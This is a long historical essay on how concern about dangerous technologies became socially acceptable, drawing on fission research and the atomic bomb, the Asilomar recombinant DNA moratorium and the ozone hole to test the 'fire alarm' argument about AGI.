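On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose group in Paris was the only other one working on the same measurement. He suggested that they might need to hold back their results. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about something else and did not mention secrecy. In March, Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, argued for delaying the Columbia papers, and Fermi gave way because he was in the minority. Then they learned that Joliot's group had already published that fission releases neutrons.

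Szilard's friends cabled Paris with a plan. Physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, to establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Leading British physicists agreed to help, and Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts. Joliot's group replied that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late. In April they published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission released. Weart concludes that this led to official research programmes in Britain, Germany and perhaps the Soviet Union.

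A threshold cascade can stall in this way. Joliot's group did not believe everyone would keep to such a pact, and as far as they knew, only two refugees on the edge of Columbia's physics community supported it. Weart suggests they would have found the plan more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them.

A year later a similar plan worked. Fermi had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. He lost his temper when Szilard asked him to withhold the measurement, but he kept it quiet after George Pegram, the head of the department, asked him to. German scientists later got the same measurement wrong and abandoned carbon. In June 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded American journals to send him papers on fission before printing them. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed this six months earlier,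 but that the country was now essentially on a war basis.

A revealing paper from Lawrence's university had just alarmed people in the field, but Lawrence's explanation was the war. German troops were then pursuing the beaten French army. Their advance made respectable a precaution that Fermi had recently called absurd, even though it was no evidence that a bomb would work. The fall of France was close to a fire alarm moment for American physicists. It led to quick action because Szilard's circle had already worked out what to do.

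### Warnings to the government

Szilard visited Albert Einstein in July 1939, at first because Einstein knew the Queen of the Belgians and Belgium controlled large amounts of uranium in the Congo. The visits led to a letter to President Roosevelt, dated 2 August. Szilard, who had himself risked looking foolish for years, later praised Einstein for his willingness to sound an alarm that might prove false, and said that most scientists' real fear is making fools of themselves. His remark is direct testimony for the fear shame hypothesis.

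The letter had less influence than is often claimed. Roosevelt set up a small committee, which achieved little. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Wellerstein told Grace that the turning point came from Britain. In 1941 British scientists concluded that America could build a bomb without great difficulty, and an emissary persuaded Vannevar Bush, a senior organiser of American war research, of this. Szilard had wanted the Allies to investigate the weapon before Germany did, so the government response he sought was itself a step towards the bomb.

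Inside the secret project, people talked about danger fairly freely. Bess (2022) recounts in *Planet in Peril* that Teller asked a small group at Berkeley in 1942 whether an atomic explosion might set off a reaction in the air's nitrogen and burn the atmosphere. Hans Bethe calculated that this was extremely unlikely, and Emil Konopinski later helped show in detail why it could not happen. On the evening before the first test, in July 1945, Fermi offered to take bets on whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

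Others worried about what would follow the war. Bush urged the Secretary of War to plan for international control of the bomb. In May 1945, Szilard and the chemist Harold Urey took their concerns to James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State, and left frustrated, according to The Nuclear World's *The Science & Politics of Leo Szilard*. In June, Szilard and several colleagues in Chicago wrote the Franck Report, in which they urged demonstrating the bomb before any attack. Szilard also drafted a petition, which the Nuclear Museum describes as more moderate than his first version. In it he argued that atomic attacks could not be justified until Japan knew the peace terms and had a chance to surrender.

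### What 6 August 1945 changed

Most of the world first heard of atomic weapons when President Truman announced the attack on Hiroshima. That evening the American broadcaster H. V. Kaltenborn told listeners that the United States might have created a Frankenstein, and that somebody could soon use the weapon against it. Within two weeks the *Saturday Review* published Norman Cousins's editorial "Modern Man Is Obsolete", which argued that only world government could now keep people safe.

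Americans feared the bomb but also approved of its use. In a Gallup poll in August 1945, 85 per cent approved of using it on Japanese cities. Leonard Cottrell and Sylvia Eberhart studied American opinion in the summer of 1946 and found that most people saw a real danger of an atomic attack on the United States, but few said they worried about it much. People could now admit to fear without looking foolish, yet most went on with their lives.

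Scientists from the project could at last speak in public. They formed a national federation, lobbied Congress for civilian control of atomic energy, and in December 1945 founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in Chicago. Bush had warned Truman in September that one path led to a secret arms race and another to international collaboration. Wellerstein told Grace that international control was a very common idea in the first years after the war, even among military men.

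Hiroshima meets most of the definition of a fire alarm moment. It has an exact date, and afterwards a senator or a general could voice a fear that a physicist had struggled to get heard in 1939. People had seen the same headlines and knew that others had seen them. The main evidence that they also knew others were worried is the tone of public discussion.

But this alarm came only with the finished weapon, after it had killed tens of thousands of people, which fits Yudkowsky's expectation about AGI. Hiroshima could still serve as a warning about nuclear war because the Soviet Union did not test a bomb until 1949, which gave governments four years to respond. Hiroshima showed that the weapon worked, but not how likely nuclear war was. *Nuclear war as a global catastrophic risk* notes that estimates of that likelihood still range from zero to certainty and rest largely on intuition.

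### Nobody agreed on the way out

Grace doubts that Hiroshima was a fire alarm partly because it is unclear what evacuating would have meant. Surrender seems like a natural candidate to her, but Japan had not surrendered three days later, when the United States bombed Nagasaki. She suspects that the analogy may be wrong, and it is, partly because three days gave a divided government little time to establish what had happened and agree on terms. Japan's leaders gave in only after the Soviet Union had also declared war on them, and historians still argue over how much the bombs contributed. Surrender also could not protect anyone from the next war, even though it could protect Japan from American bombs.

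The Baruch Plan was the main attempt at a common response. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, proposed to a United Nations commission that an international authority control all dangerous nuclear activity and inspect every country. No state could veto the punishment of violators, and the United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted countries to ban the weapons and destroy existing stocks first.

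Baruch's order of steps would have opened the Soviet Union to inspection while America still had the only bombs. Gromyko's would have required America to disarm before anyone could check that others were not building bombs. In December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent. Stalin had already responded to Hiroshima within two weeks by setting up a special committee to speed up work on a Soviet bomb.

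Grace's doubt is therefore well founded, and confusion over what to do was not the only problem. Common knowledge can be enough to empty a burning building, because each person already wants to leave. But a government that gave up the bomb while a rival secretly kept one would be in more danger, however sincerely both feared nuclear war. Bess argues that efforts to rein in dangerous technologies have failed because of this kind of rivalry. That describes 1946 well but is too sweeping for the decades that followed.

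### Fear came in waves

Public alarm faded in the late 1940s and returned after the Castle Bravo test of 1 March 1954, when the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll. The explosion was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers had predicted. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, one of whose 23 crew died that September. More than 30 million people in Japan signed petitions against nuclear weapons. In July 1955 Bertrand Russell, Einstein and nine others issued a manifesto warning that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race.

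Bravo was a warning shot. After it, people could demand an end to the tests, which was a narrower goal than world government. Scientists could also measure the harm. *Between complacency and panic* (Henderson, 2020) describes how the biochemist Herman Kalckar campaigned to monitor the population for strontium-90, a radioactive product of the tests. Kalckar wanted experts to inform people in a way that encouraged "sober, continued, active concern".

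American officials also tried to control how frightened people were. They feared that the public would panic in an attack or be too complacent to prepare for one. In April 1954, weeks after Bravo, President Eisenhower warned against both exaggerating the danger and growing complacent. Warnings like this made moderate worry respectable, but they also let officials treat anyone more worried as hysterical.

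The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opened talks on a test ban in 1958 and stopped testing for nearly three years, until Soviet tests resumed in 1961. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the two superpowers close to war. In August 1963 the three governments signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The crisis probably gave Kennedy and Khrushchev a stronger motive to agree, but others had been demanding a test ban for nine years. The treaty allowed underground tests, so the arms race continued out of public view. Public concern fell, while the world's stock of warheads roughly doubled to about 70,000 by 1986.

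No single event explains the next wave of public worry. In 1980 the American researcher Randall Forsberg called for both superpowers to freeze the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons. New missiles in Europe and careless talk of winnable nuclear wars brought her support, and in June 1982 about a million people marched in New York. *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, reached some 100 million viewers in November 1983. It came more than a year after the march, and polls before and after the broadcast found little change in opinion, so it did not start the worry in the way Yudkowsky imagines a Hollywood film starting a panic about AI.

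That September a Soviet early-warning system had wrongly reported an American missile attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. The public did not learn of this for years, so one of the more dangerous nights of the Cold War had no effect on public fear. More recently, participants in a Hoover Institution roundtable regretted that neither leaders nor the public have any personal memory of the danger.

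| Question | Hiroshima, 1945 | Castle Bravo, 1954 | Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | Freeze movement, early 1980s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was there a datable event? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No single one |
| Among whom did worry become acceptable? | Press, public, scientists and officials | The Japanese public above all; critics of testing elsewhere | It already was acceptable; the crisis mainly affected leaders | Large parts of the public in America and Western Europe |
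| Did people know that others agreed? | Probably, from the shared news | Yes in Japan, from the petitions | They knew others had followed the crisis | Yes, from marches and local votes |
| Did they agree on what to do? | No | Many agreed on ending tests | The three governments agreed on a partial test ban | Many backed a freeze, but Reagan's government refused |
| How much had been done before? | Secrecy among physicists, the Franck Report, Bush's proposals | Failed talks on control; secret studies of fallout | Four years of test-ban talks | The test ban and several arms treaties |

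### Who paid for speaking up

In 1939, Rabi warned Szilard that he was alone at Columbia in wanting secrecy, and that his position there would become difficult and eventually impossible. After Hiroshima, people could say they feared the bomb, but opposing their government's policy on it could still end a career.

Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, advised against a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb in 1949. In June 1954, less than four months after Bravo, the Atomic Energy Commission voted four to one to take away his security clearance. The original charges included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb and his past ties to Communists. The commission's majority based its decision on his character and associations and denied punishing him for his opinions, so he was not clearly punished for giving a warning, though many scientists believed he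 was. Former friends shunned Teller for years because he had testified against Oppenheimer.

Linus Pauling, a chemist who campaigned against nuclear tests, had trouble getting a passport in the early 1950s, and in 1960 a Senate subcommittee demanded to know who had helped him collect signatures for a petition to the United Nations. The Norwegian Nobel Committee announced his Peace Prize on 10 October 1963, the day the test ban came into force.

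## Recombinant DNA: scientists who raised the alarm about their own work

In 1939 Szilard could not persuade physicists to hold back their results on fission. In July 1974 eleven American biologists asked researchers worldwide to put off certain genetic experiments, and every laboratory seems to have complied, although the experiments had not harmed anyone. People often cite the episode as a success for scientists who saw a danger in their own technology and acted early. Grace (2015) checked that account in *The Asilomar Conference*, a MIRI study, and found that much of it is true, but that the danger turned out to be very small.

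### What the biologists feared

Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. Some enzymes leave sticky ends when they cut DNA, and two pieces with matching ends will join even if one comes from a frog and the other from a bacterium. To copy the foreign piece, a researcher attaches it to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry apart from their chromosome, and puts the plasmid into a bacterium. When the bacterium multiplies, it copies the foreign DNA along with its own.

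The usual host was *E. coli*. Biologists had studied it so much that, according to Invention & Technology's *The DNA Dilemma*, it was arguably the best-understood species in the world, humans included. But *E. coli* also lives in the human gut and swaps genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. Biologists worried that a laboratory strain might escape with genes from a tumour virus and spread cancer, or that it might pass on resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make a poison such as botulinum toxin. Allan Campbell of Stanford University saw a minute chance that genes for capturing nitrogen would get into new species and upset the chemical cycles that living things depend on. He thought a few thousand extra cancer deaths seemed less significant by comparison.

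### From a phone call to a moratorium

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to join bacterial DNA to DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumours in animals. His graduate student Janet Mertz described the plan on a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Robert Pollack, who taught the course, told her the experiment was dangerous and outrageous, then rang Berg and told him the same.

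Berg was annoyed and incredulous, but he asked colleagues what they thought. He realized he could not be certain that his own staff were safe, and he put the work on hold. Accounts differ on how much he gave up. Maxine Singer, a biochemist at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), wrote that putting the new DNA into *E. coli* was the next logical step. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* states that Berg had not planned to do so deliberately.

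Pollack later admitted that he would probably have explained his worries away if they had threatened his own research. Berg, Singer and James Watson noticed that colleagues considered their own experiments safe but were less sure about other people's. Pollack was well placed to speak first because he understood the experiment and had nothing to lose if Berg stopped.

In the summer of 1971, after Berg lectured at a summer school in Sicily, about eighty people sat up until midnight drinking beer and arguing about the hazards, as *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* recounts. That year Berg asked Francis Crick, Watson's partner in the discovery, for his opinion, and Crick had no comment. Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, attributes this partly to Crick's psychological state at the time and partly to his reluctance to pursue social and political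 questions. So Crick was not silent because he judged the experiment safe, though a colleague could easily have thought so.

Berg organised a first meeting on laboratory hazards in January 1973, at the Asilomar conference centre in California. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* quotes one attendee, Francis Black of Yale, who warned that safety measures would use up grants and slow research, and argued that biologists who believed in their mission to control cancer should accept some risk.

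In June 1973 Herbert Boyer told the Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids about a much easier way to join DNA from any two organisms. Several people immediately pointed out the hazards and kept discussing them informally that evening. The next morning the participants voted overwhelmingly to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the matter. A smaller but still substantial majority voted to make the request public. By voting, the participants also learned how many of their colleagues were worried. The conference chairs, Singer and Söll (1973), wrote that some of the new molecules were "potentially hazardous to both laboratory workers and the public".

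The Academy turned to Berg, who formed a committee. By then other scientists were asking for plasmids, and some planned the kind of tumour-virus experiment that he had given up. "I was really shocked," he recalled in Time's *Doomsday*. In April 1974 the committee agreed to call for a pause.

The committee's letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, appeared in *Science* on 26 July. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. For experiments that put other animal DNA into bacteria, they asked only for careful thought beforehand. They also called for an NIH advisory committee and an international meeting. They conceded that the risk was "potential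 rather than demonstrated" and that waiting might mean losing some worthwhile experiments.

The signatories included Watson, as well as Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the new method together. Critics could hardly dismiss them as outsiders or rivals who wanted to hold the field back. Joliot's group had seen no such backing for secrecy in 1939. Berg's committee also kept its list of experiments short, partly so that others would accept it. Many scientists protested, but they all observed the moratorium though nobody enforced it.

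In her later essay, Grace counts recombinant DNA among the dangers people addressed without a fire alarm, because concern spread from a few people and other scientists opposed it until the end. That fairly describes how the letter came about, but the letter itself was close to a fire alarm for molecular biologists. The field's leaders signed it, it appeared on a known date in a journal their colleagues read, and it specified which experiments worried scientists should postpone. There was no new evidence of harm. Disputed evidence can therefore lead to common knowledge that caution is acceptable, at least in a small profession. Yudkowsky's argument about AGI leaves out this possibility.

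### The last night at Asilomar

The international meeting took place at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975. About 150 scientists attended, along with lawyers and 16 journalists, and they had to decide whether research could resume and on what terms. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened by ruling out two subjects, the genetic engineering of people and the use of the technique for weapons. Michael Rogers covered the conference as a journalist. His *Los Angeles Times* article *We Worried About Human Extinction Before AI* (Rogers, 2023) compares the 1974 letter with a recent open letter on AI and describes contentious sessions in which careers and the freedom of research seemed to be at stake. The organisers doubted until the end that there would be any agreement.

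A session on law on the last evening did much to change that. Roger Dworkin, a law professor who had heard about the conference and asked Berg for a chance to speak, explained what might happen to scientists and their institutions if the research hurt somebody. The lawyers told Watson, who had turned against any regulation since signing the letter, that an accident could close Cold Spring Harbor, the laboratory he directed. According to Grace, many people credited the session with frightening the audience into producing recommendations the next day. Rogers adds that the scientists feared Congress would write much harsher rules if they did not write their own.

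Dworkin's talk gave people a reason for caution that did not depend on being afraid of the experiments, even though it contained nothing new about bacteria. A biologist who thought the experiments were harmless could still support rules that would protect the laboratory from a lawsuit. Similarly, an official who orders people out of a building gives them a reason to leave even if they are not afraid.

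The organisers had meant to present the final statement as their own, without a vote, because they did not expect a consensus. The participants insisted on voting and approved it overwhelmingly. Watson, Cohen and the Nobel-winning geneticist Joshua Lederberg voted against it. The organisers then edited the text further, which annoyed some who had supported it.

Cohen and Boyer both signed the 1974 letter but came to dislike what followed. Boyer called the conference a nightmare. Cohen remembered an "almost religious fervor" and said that people who disagreed were afraid to say so. Henry Bourne, who wrote a history based partly on their accounts, suggests that this fear produced the apparent consensus. The accounts of two unhappy participants don't prove that, and three eminent scientists did vote no. But if Cohen was right, the social pressure had reversed since 1971, making it awkward to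 speak against precautions. A general reluctance to stand out would explain both situations, whereas fear shame explains only the earlier one.

### Rules that could loosen

The NIH guidelines, issued in July 1976, required physical barriers and weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive if they escaped, with stricter versions of both for riskier experiments. The physical levels ran from P1, ordinary good laboratory practice, to P4, which required airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on leaving. The biological levels ran from EK1, which allowed the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, unlikely to settle in the human bowel, to EK3. EK2 required a strain so weakened that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory, and EK3 also required researchers to test the strain by feeding it to animals. The weakened strains later proved hardier than their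 designers had believed.

The guidelines were not law, but the NIH paid for most of the research and could withdraw its money. Companies were free to ignore the guidelines but followed them, more rigorously than most universities did, according to Grace. Robert Sinsheimer, a biologist at the California Institute of Technology, wanted broader restrictions than the guidelines imposed. According to the National Library of Medicine, Berg and Singer criticised him for running what they considered recombinant DNA experiments in his own laboratory.

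By then the public had joined the argument. In the summer of 1976, the city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, held hearings on Harvard University's plan to build a P3 laboratory there. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, warned of "monsters" and asked whether this was the answer to Dr Frankenstein's dream. Protesters marched in Cambridge and San Francisco. Opponents imagined viruses that would kill only one racial group, and improvements to intelligence that only the rich could afford. Baltimore had kept such subjects out of the discussions at Asilomar.

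Cambridge temporarily banned the research and appointed a review board made up mostly of non-scientists. After months of hearing evidence, the board recommended allowing the work under the NIH guidelines with some extra safeguards. Its members had no careers in the field to protect, and they reached roughly the same view as the scientists at Asilomar. Fifty years later people still argue over whether the episode is a good model for governing technology, and in June 2026 the MIT Museum held a symposium on it and restaged the debate as theater, according to MIT STS Program's *Michael John Gorman Publishes Op-Ed in the Observer* (2026).

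Members of Congress proposed several bills to control the research, but none became law. By 1977, according to Distillations, the controversy left Berg hardly any time for his own work. He later told Grace that interest in a ban faded once people saw commercial prospects in the technique. Researchers also made huge numbers of recombinant organisms without serious consequences, and the NIH gradually relaxed the guidelines from the late 1970s. Berg said that the experiments eventually became easy enough for a high school class.

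### Was the precaution wasted?

Watson called the moratorium "a silly emotional response" that scientists should be ashamed of. Berg believes it won scientists public trust and that the technology may owe much of its success to their early caution. Rogers thinks the rules worked well enough, and notes that there have been no genetic engineering disasters in fifty years. But if the organisms were nearly harmless, there would probably have been none without the rules either.

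It is fairer to judge the biologists by what they could have known in 1974. They had some grounds for confidence. Most mutant bacteria they had made were weak, and the microbiologist Bernard Davis argued that natural selection would work against recombinant ones too. But they did not know that microbes in nature take up foreign DNA all the time, which makes the laboratory hybrids seem much less strange. Grace found that scientists still disagree about whether their predecessors should have known better. She found no strong evidence that danger had been close, or any strong argument for safety that the biologists had overlooked.

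Scientists could urge caution without thinking harm was likely, because even a small chance of releasing a new disease that nobody could recall arguably justified delaying a few kinds of experiment for seven months. The precautions were also useful whether or not the feared danger was real. Many biochemists had entered the field without training in microbiology and handled viruses much as they would chemicals, and the new rules forced them to learn safer habits. However, Baltimore thinks worry about engineered weapons probably distracted people from natural ones, which he considers the more likely threat.

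The precautions might not have been enough if the danger had been real. Grace imagines that dangerous organisms escape about once a month and that safety rules halve the rate. If the organisms cause stomach aches, the rules prevent half the harm. If a single escape would destroy civilisation, the rules only delay that by about a month. She is also unsure whether the scientists would have halted the whole field if the experiments had looked more dangerous, since most of them wanted to continue and a significant minority believed nobody should ever restrict science.

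Fifty years after Asilomar, Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) write in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* that its profound consequences still reverberate. Others writing around the anniversary fault the biologists for worrying too narrowly. Cobb notes that Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who campaigned against biological weapons, was absent and could have deepened the discussion of that threat. *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment* criticises the habit, formed in 1975, of equating containment with safety. That habit is little help with organisms meant for release, such as genetically modified crops.

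### An unusually easy case

Worry became respectable among the biologists well before it reached the public, so the five questions have different answers for the two groups.

| Question | Molecular biologists, 1971–75 | The wider public, 1976 onwards |
|---|---|---|
| Was there a datable event? | Yes, the letter of July 1974 | Locally, the Cambridge hearings |
| Among whom did worry become acceptable? | Most of the field, though eminent critics remained | Activists, city councillors and some members of Congress |
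| Did people know that others agreed? | Yes, from two conference votes and the signatures | Partly, from hearings and protests |
| Did they agree on what to do? | Largely: a pause, then graded containment | No: proposals ran from the NIH guidelines to a ban |
| How much had been done before? | Berg's own pause, a meeting on tumour viruses and the request to the Academy | The moratorium, Asilomar and the NIH guidelines |

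The biologists had advantages the physicists lacked. A few hundred people, many of whom knew one another, could settle most of the matter among themselves, and most of them depended on the same funder. The pause was short and covered few experiments, and no wartime enemy stood to gain from it. The astronomer Martin Rees suspects a voluntary agreement would be harder to reach today because science is larger, more competitive and more commercial.

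The biologists had also been thinking about their responsibilities. The atomic bomb and the Vietnam War had prompted debate on American campuses about the social role of scientists, and Mertz traced her concern to her time at MIT. In 1970 Singer had invited Berg to dinner with the bioethicist Leon Kass, who afterwards suggested writing to a journal to draw attention to ethical problems.

Above all, the danger they feared was near. Grace found no sign that anyone had foreseen the technique years ahead, and little evidence that those at Asilomar prepared for distant risks. Baltimore told her that they spent little time on dangers more than five years away because they were busy with experiments that were already possible.

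## The ozone hole: action before and after the discovery

In the mid-1970s many Americans gave up aerosol deodorant and hair spray because two chemists had calculated that the gas in the cans would damage the ozone layer. Nobody had yet measured any damage. The biologists at Asilomar had also acted on a potential danger, but the danger to the ozone layer turned out to be real. The hole over Antarctica was discovered eleven years after the chemists' warning, although people often remember the discovery as the start of the story.

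### How CFCs destroy ozone

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), compounds of chlorine, fluorine and carbon, came into use around 1930 as nonflammable, nontoxic refrigerants. Manufacturers later used them to propel sprays, blow foam and clean electronics. CFCs hardly react with anything in the lower atmosphere, so they stay there. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock measured traces of them and found that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still in the air.

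F. Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, worked out in 1973 where the gases would end up. They drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms. Finlayson-Pitts, Blake and Ravishankara (2022), in *F. Sherwood Rowland*, a memoir of their colleague, give the two reactions that follow:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

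A chlorine atom destroys a molecule of ozone (O₃) in the first reaction, and the second reaction frees the atom to destroy another. One atom can remove up to 100,000 ozone molecules this way, according to *Ozone Warning*, a 1988 Los Angeles Times profile of Rowland. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer, and studies from 1974 suggested that losing 5 per cent of the ozone would cause 8,000 more cases a year in the United States. When Rowland's wife asked how the work was going, he told her it was going very well, but that he thought it meant the end of the world.

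### Shoppers moved first

*Nature* published Molina and Rowland's paper in June 1974. It attracted little notice until September, when Rowland told a press conference that a tenth of the ozone layer could disappear within 50 years. In November the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, petitioned the Consumer Product Safety Commission to ban CFC sprays. The commission rejected the petition the following July by three votes to two.

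By then some companies had stopped waiting for the government. On 17 June 1975 SC Johnson, the maker of Johnson Wax, removed CFCs from all its production lines. The company recalls that an industry executive had urged it to wait for a longer study instead of acting on "emotion". Its own scientists had told it only that the hypothesis might be right. Oregon banned CFC sprays that June.

American aerosols released 511 million pounds of CFCs in 1973 and about 300 million in 1977, according to EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15 [1978]* (1978), a press release from the Environmental Protection Agency. Emissions therefore fell by about two-fifths before the federal ban took effect. Some of the drop came from manufacturers changing the propellant rather than from consumers changing what they bought, though the manufacturers were partly responding to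 their customers.

Susan Solomon, an atmospheric chemist who later studied the hole in Antarctica, remembers a campaign to "get on the stick", meaning to switch to stick deodorant. In the Your Undivided Attention podcast episode *The Crisis That United Humanity*, she says that even people who doubt an environmental problem will often act on it if doing so isn't too hard. Switching also carried little risk of embarrassment, because a shopper who picks up a stick deodorant does not look frightened and may simply prefer it.

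### The report of 1976

Grace suggests that the closest thing to a fire alarm for ozone was a 1976 report from the National Academy of Sciences, which seemed to her to have led to a round of national bans. The Academy's scientists found that the evidence supported Molina and Rowland, but their committee recommended waiting up to two years for better data, then regulating selectively only if an ozone loss of more than a few per cent still looked like a major possibility. Physics Today reported the advice under the title *Academy delays decision on fluorocarbon regulation*, and Science News' *Aerosols, Ozone and the NAS* (1976) had "Delay Urged" in its headline.

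Within a month of the report's release on 13 September, federal agencies began to announce plans to phase out CFC sprays, as Resources' *Aerosol Sprays* noted at the time. They probably moved this quickly because officials had decided the year before how to respond if the theory was confirmed. In June 1975 a federal task force had called CFC releases "a legitimate cause for concern". As Environmental Law Reporter's *Synthetics, Latent Risks and Governmental Response* (1975) describes, the task force wanted to end uses that released the two main CFCs unless somebody disproved a major part of the theory, and it looked to the Academy's study for confirmation. When the confirmation came, the agencies acted on it and set aside the advice to delay.

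The report therefore worked rather like a fire alarm for regulators. Worry was already acceptable to the public, since shoppers, companies and one state had acted before the report appeared. The agencies issued their ban on 17 March 1978, and it took effect that October. The ban cut the use of CFCs in American aerosols by about 95 per cent, according to the Federal Register (1993), and aerosols had accounted for more than half of the country's CFC use.

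### What the warning cost Rowland

The industry had fought back from the start. In 1975 DuPont, the world's largest producer of CFCs, ran a full-page advertisement asking for more facts "before a valuable industry is hypothesized out of existence", according to *The man who helped alert the world to a looming disaster*, an article by the environmental campaign group EIA. But DuPont also promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment.

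Other companies were less polite. In August 1977 the president of an aerosol firm suggested that the KGB was orchestrating the criticism of CFCs. The Los Angeles Times reported that industry officials followed Rowland to his talks, where some asked hostile questions, and that organisers of professional meetings sometimes quietly withdrew his invitations to speak. Senator Dale Bumpers, who held hearings on ozone, recalled that the industry had tried to make Rowland look like an oddball with a crazy scheme.

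His fellow chemists kept their distance too. Finlayson-Pitts and colleagues report that invitations to give seminars dried up for almost a decade, and that few graduate students or young researchers applied to work with him. According to the New Statesman (2012), industry groups did not ask him to speak for twelve years. Even Lovelock, whose measurements had prompted the research, thought he was going too far and called for a "bit of British caution".

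Rowland lost influence for a time, but he kept his career. An official at the Environmental Protection Agency said the agency had come under pressure to leave him out of meetings or to invite an industry scientist to answer him. The National Academy of Sciences still elected him a member in 1978, and he won several leading prizes and shared the Nobel Prize in 1995.

Fear shame explains only part of this. The companies had a business to protect, so they would have had a motive to attack Rowland even if some event had made fear respectable. Some critics also objected to his campaigning more than to his fear. Kevin Fay, who ran the industry's lobby group, asked whether being an advocate coloured a scientist's judgment, and an industry consultant found Rowland impatient and sarcastic. The silence of university chemistry departments is better evidence of a social penalty, because most of their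 members had no CFC business to protect.

### The lull and the discovery

In 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency proposed extending its rules beyond aerosols, after an Academy report predicted an eventual ozone loss of 16 per cent. The Academy's later estimates were lower. A timeline from the New Jersey Institute of Technology gives 5 to 9 per cent for March 1982, while *There's Money in the Air*, a study of DuPont's strategy (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), gives 2 to 4 per cent for the Academy's reports of this period.

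The Reagan administration was reluctant to make new rules, and the public had lost interest once the sprays were gone. DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes, and world production of CFCs began to rise again. People were adjusting their concern to the evidence, much as Grace expects, but the evidence was misleading.

Diplomats kept working during the lull. On 22 March 1985 twenty countries signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on ozone research but set no limits on CFCs. Governments also agreed to resume talks on a protocol that would set limits, and hoped to finish within two years.

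Eight weeks later, on 16 May, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported in *Nature* that the ozone above their station at Halley Bay was falling every spring to about 40 per cent below its 1960s level. Finlayson-Pitts and colleagues write that the hole ultimately led to the Vienna Convention, but the convention was adopted before the discovery was published. Their mistake shows how easily people credit a dramatic event with causing action that came before it.

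Scientists had expected a slow global decline and had no model that predicted a hole. Benedick (2005) explains why there was so little warning in his testimony to the US Senate, *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*. Chlorine over Antarctica had risen from its natural level of 0.6 parts per billion to more than two without any visible effect on ozone. The ozone collapsed once chlorine passed that level. The British team had hesitated to publish because the result seemed too fantastic.

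The paper drew little attention at first. Public interest grew after NASA produced coloured satellite maps of the ozone loss. The *New York Times* printed one in black and white on 7 November 1985. The British study had a graph of declining readings at one station, whereas the maps showed what looked like a hole the size of a continent.

### Did the hole shape the treaty?

Negotiators met again in December 1986 and signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. It required member countries to halve CFC production by about the end of the century. Historians disagree over how much the ozone hole influenced the agreement.

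Richard Benedick, who led the American delegation, maintains that the treaty rested on theory and computer projections, because most scientists still regarded the hole as an anomaly that might have natural causes. If negotiators had relied on the hole and researchers had then traced it to the weather, opponents could have used the mistake against the whole treaty. The policy scholar Edward Parson found that all the records of the talks fit Benedick's account.

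The political scientist Karen Litfin argues that the hole created a sense of crisis that affected the talks, even though the hole was not officially part of them. Robert Watson, the NASA scientist who chaired the international assessment of ozone, showed delegates pictures of it. One delegate later compared the effect to that of testimony that a judge strikes from the record after the jury has heard it. Watson told the sociologist Rainer Grundmann that the images had made an impression, especially on delegates from the European Community.

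These accounts conflict less than they appear to, because Benedick describes the arguments that negotiators used and Litfin describes what was on their minds. Both also rely on participants' memories of a success. Governments had agreed to seek a protocol before they knew of the hole, so it cannot have prompted that decision, but it may have changed how far they were willing to go. The European Community had opposed controls, and according to Benedick its delegates once worked from an official instruction typed on the letterhead of Atochem, a French CFC producer. It still accepted a 50 per cent cut. But the Americans moved from a proposed cut of 95 per cent to one of 50 per cent while pictures of the hole were circulating, so fear of it was clearly not the only influence.

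### March 1988

Two weeks after the signing, scientists back from Antarctica announced strong evidence that chlorine was causing the hole. On 15 March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group that NASA had assembled, reported that ozone had also fallen over the Northern Hemisphere, where most people live. It put the loss since 1969 at 1.7 to 3 per cent, and at up to 6 per cent in winter.

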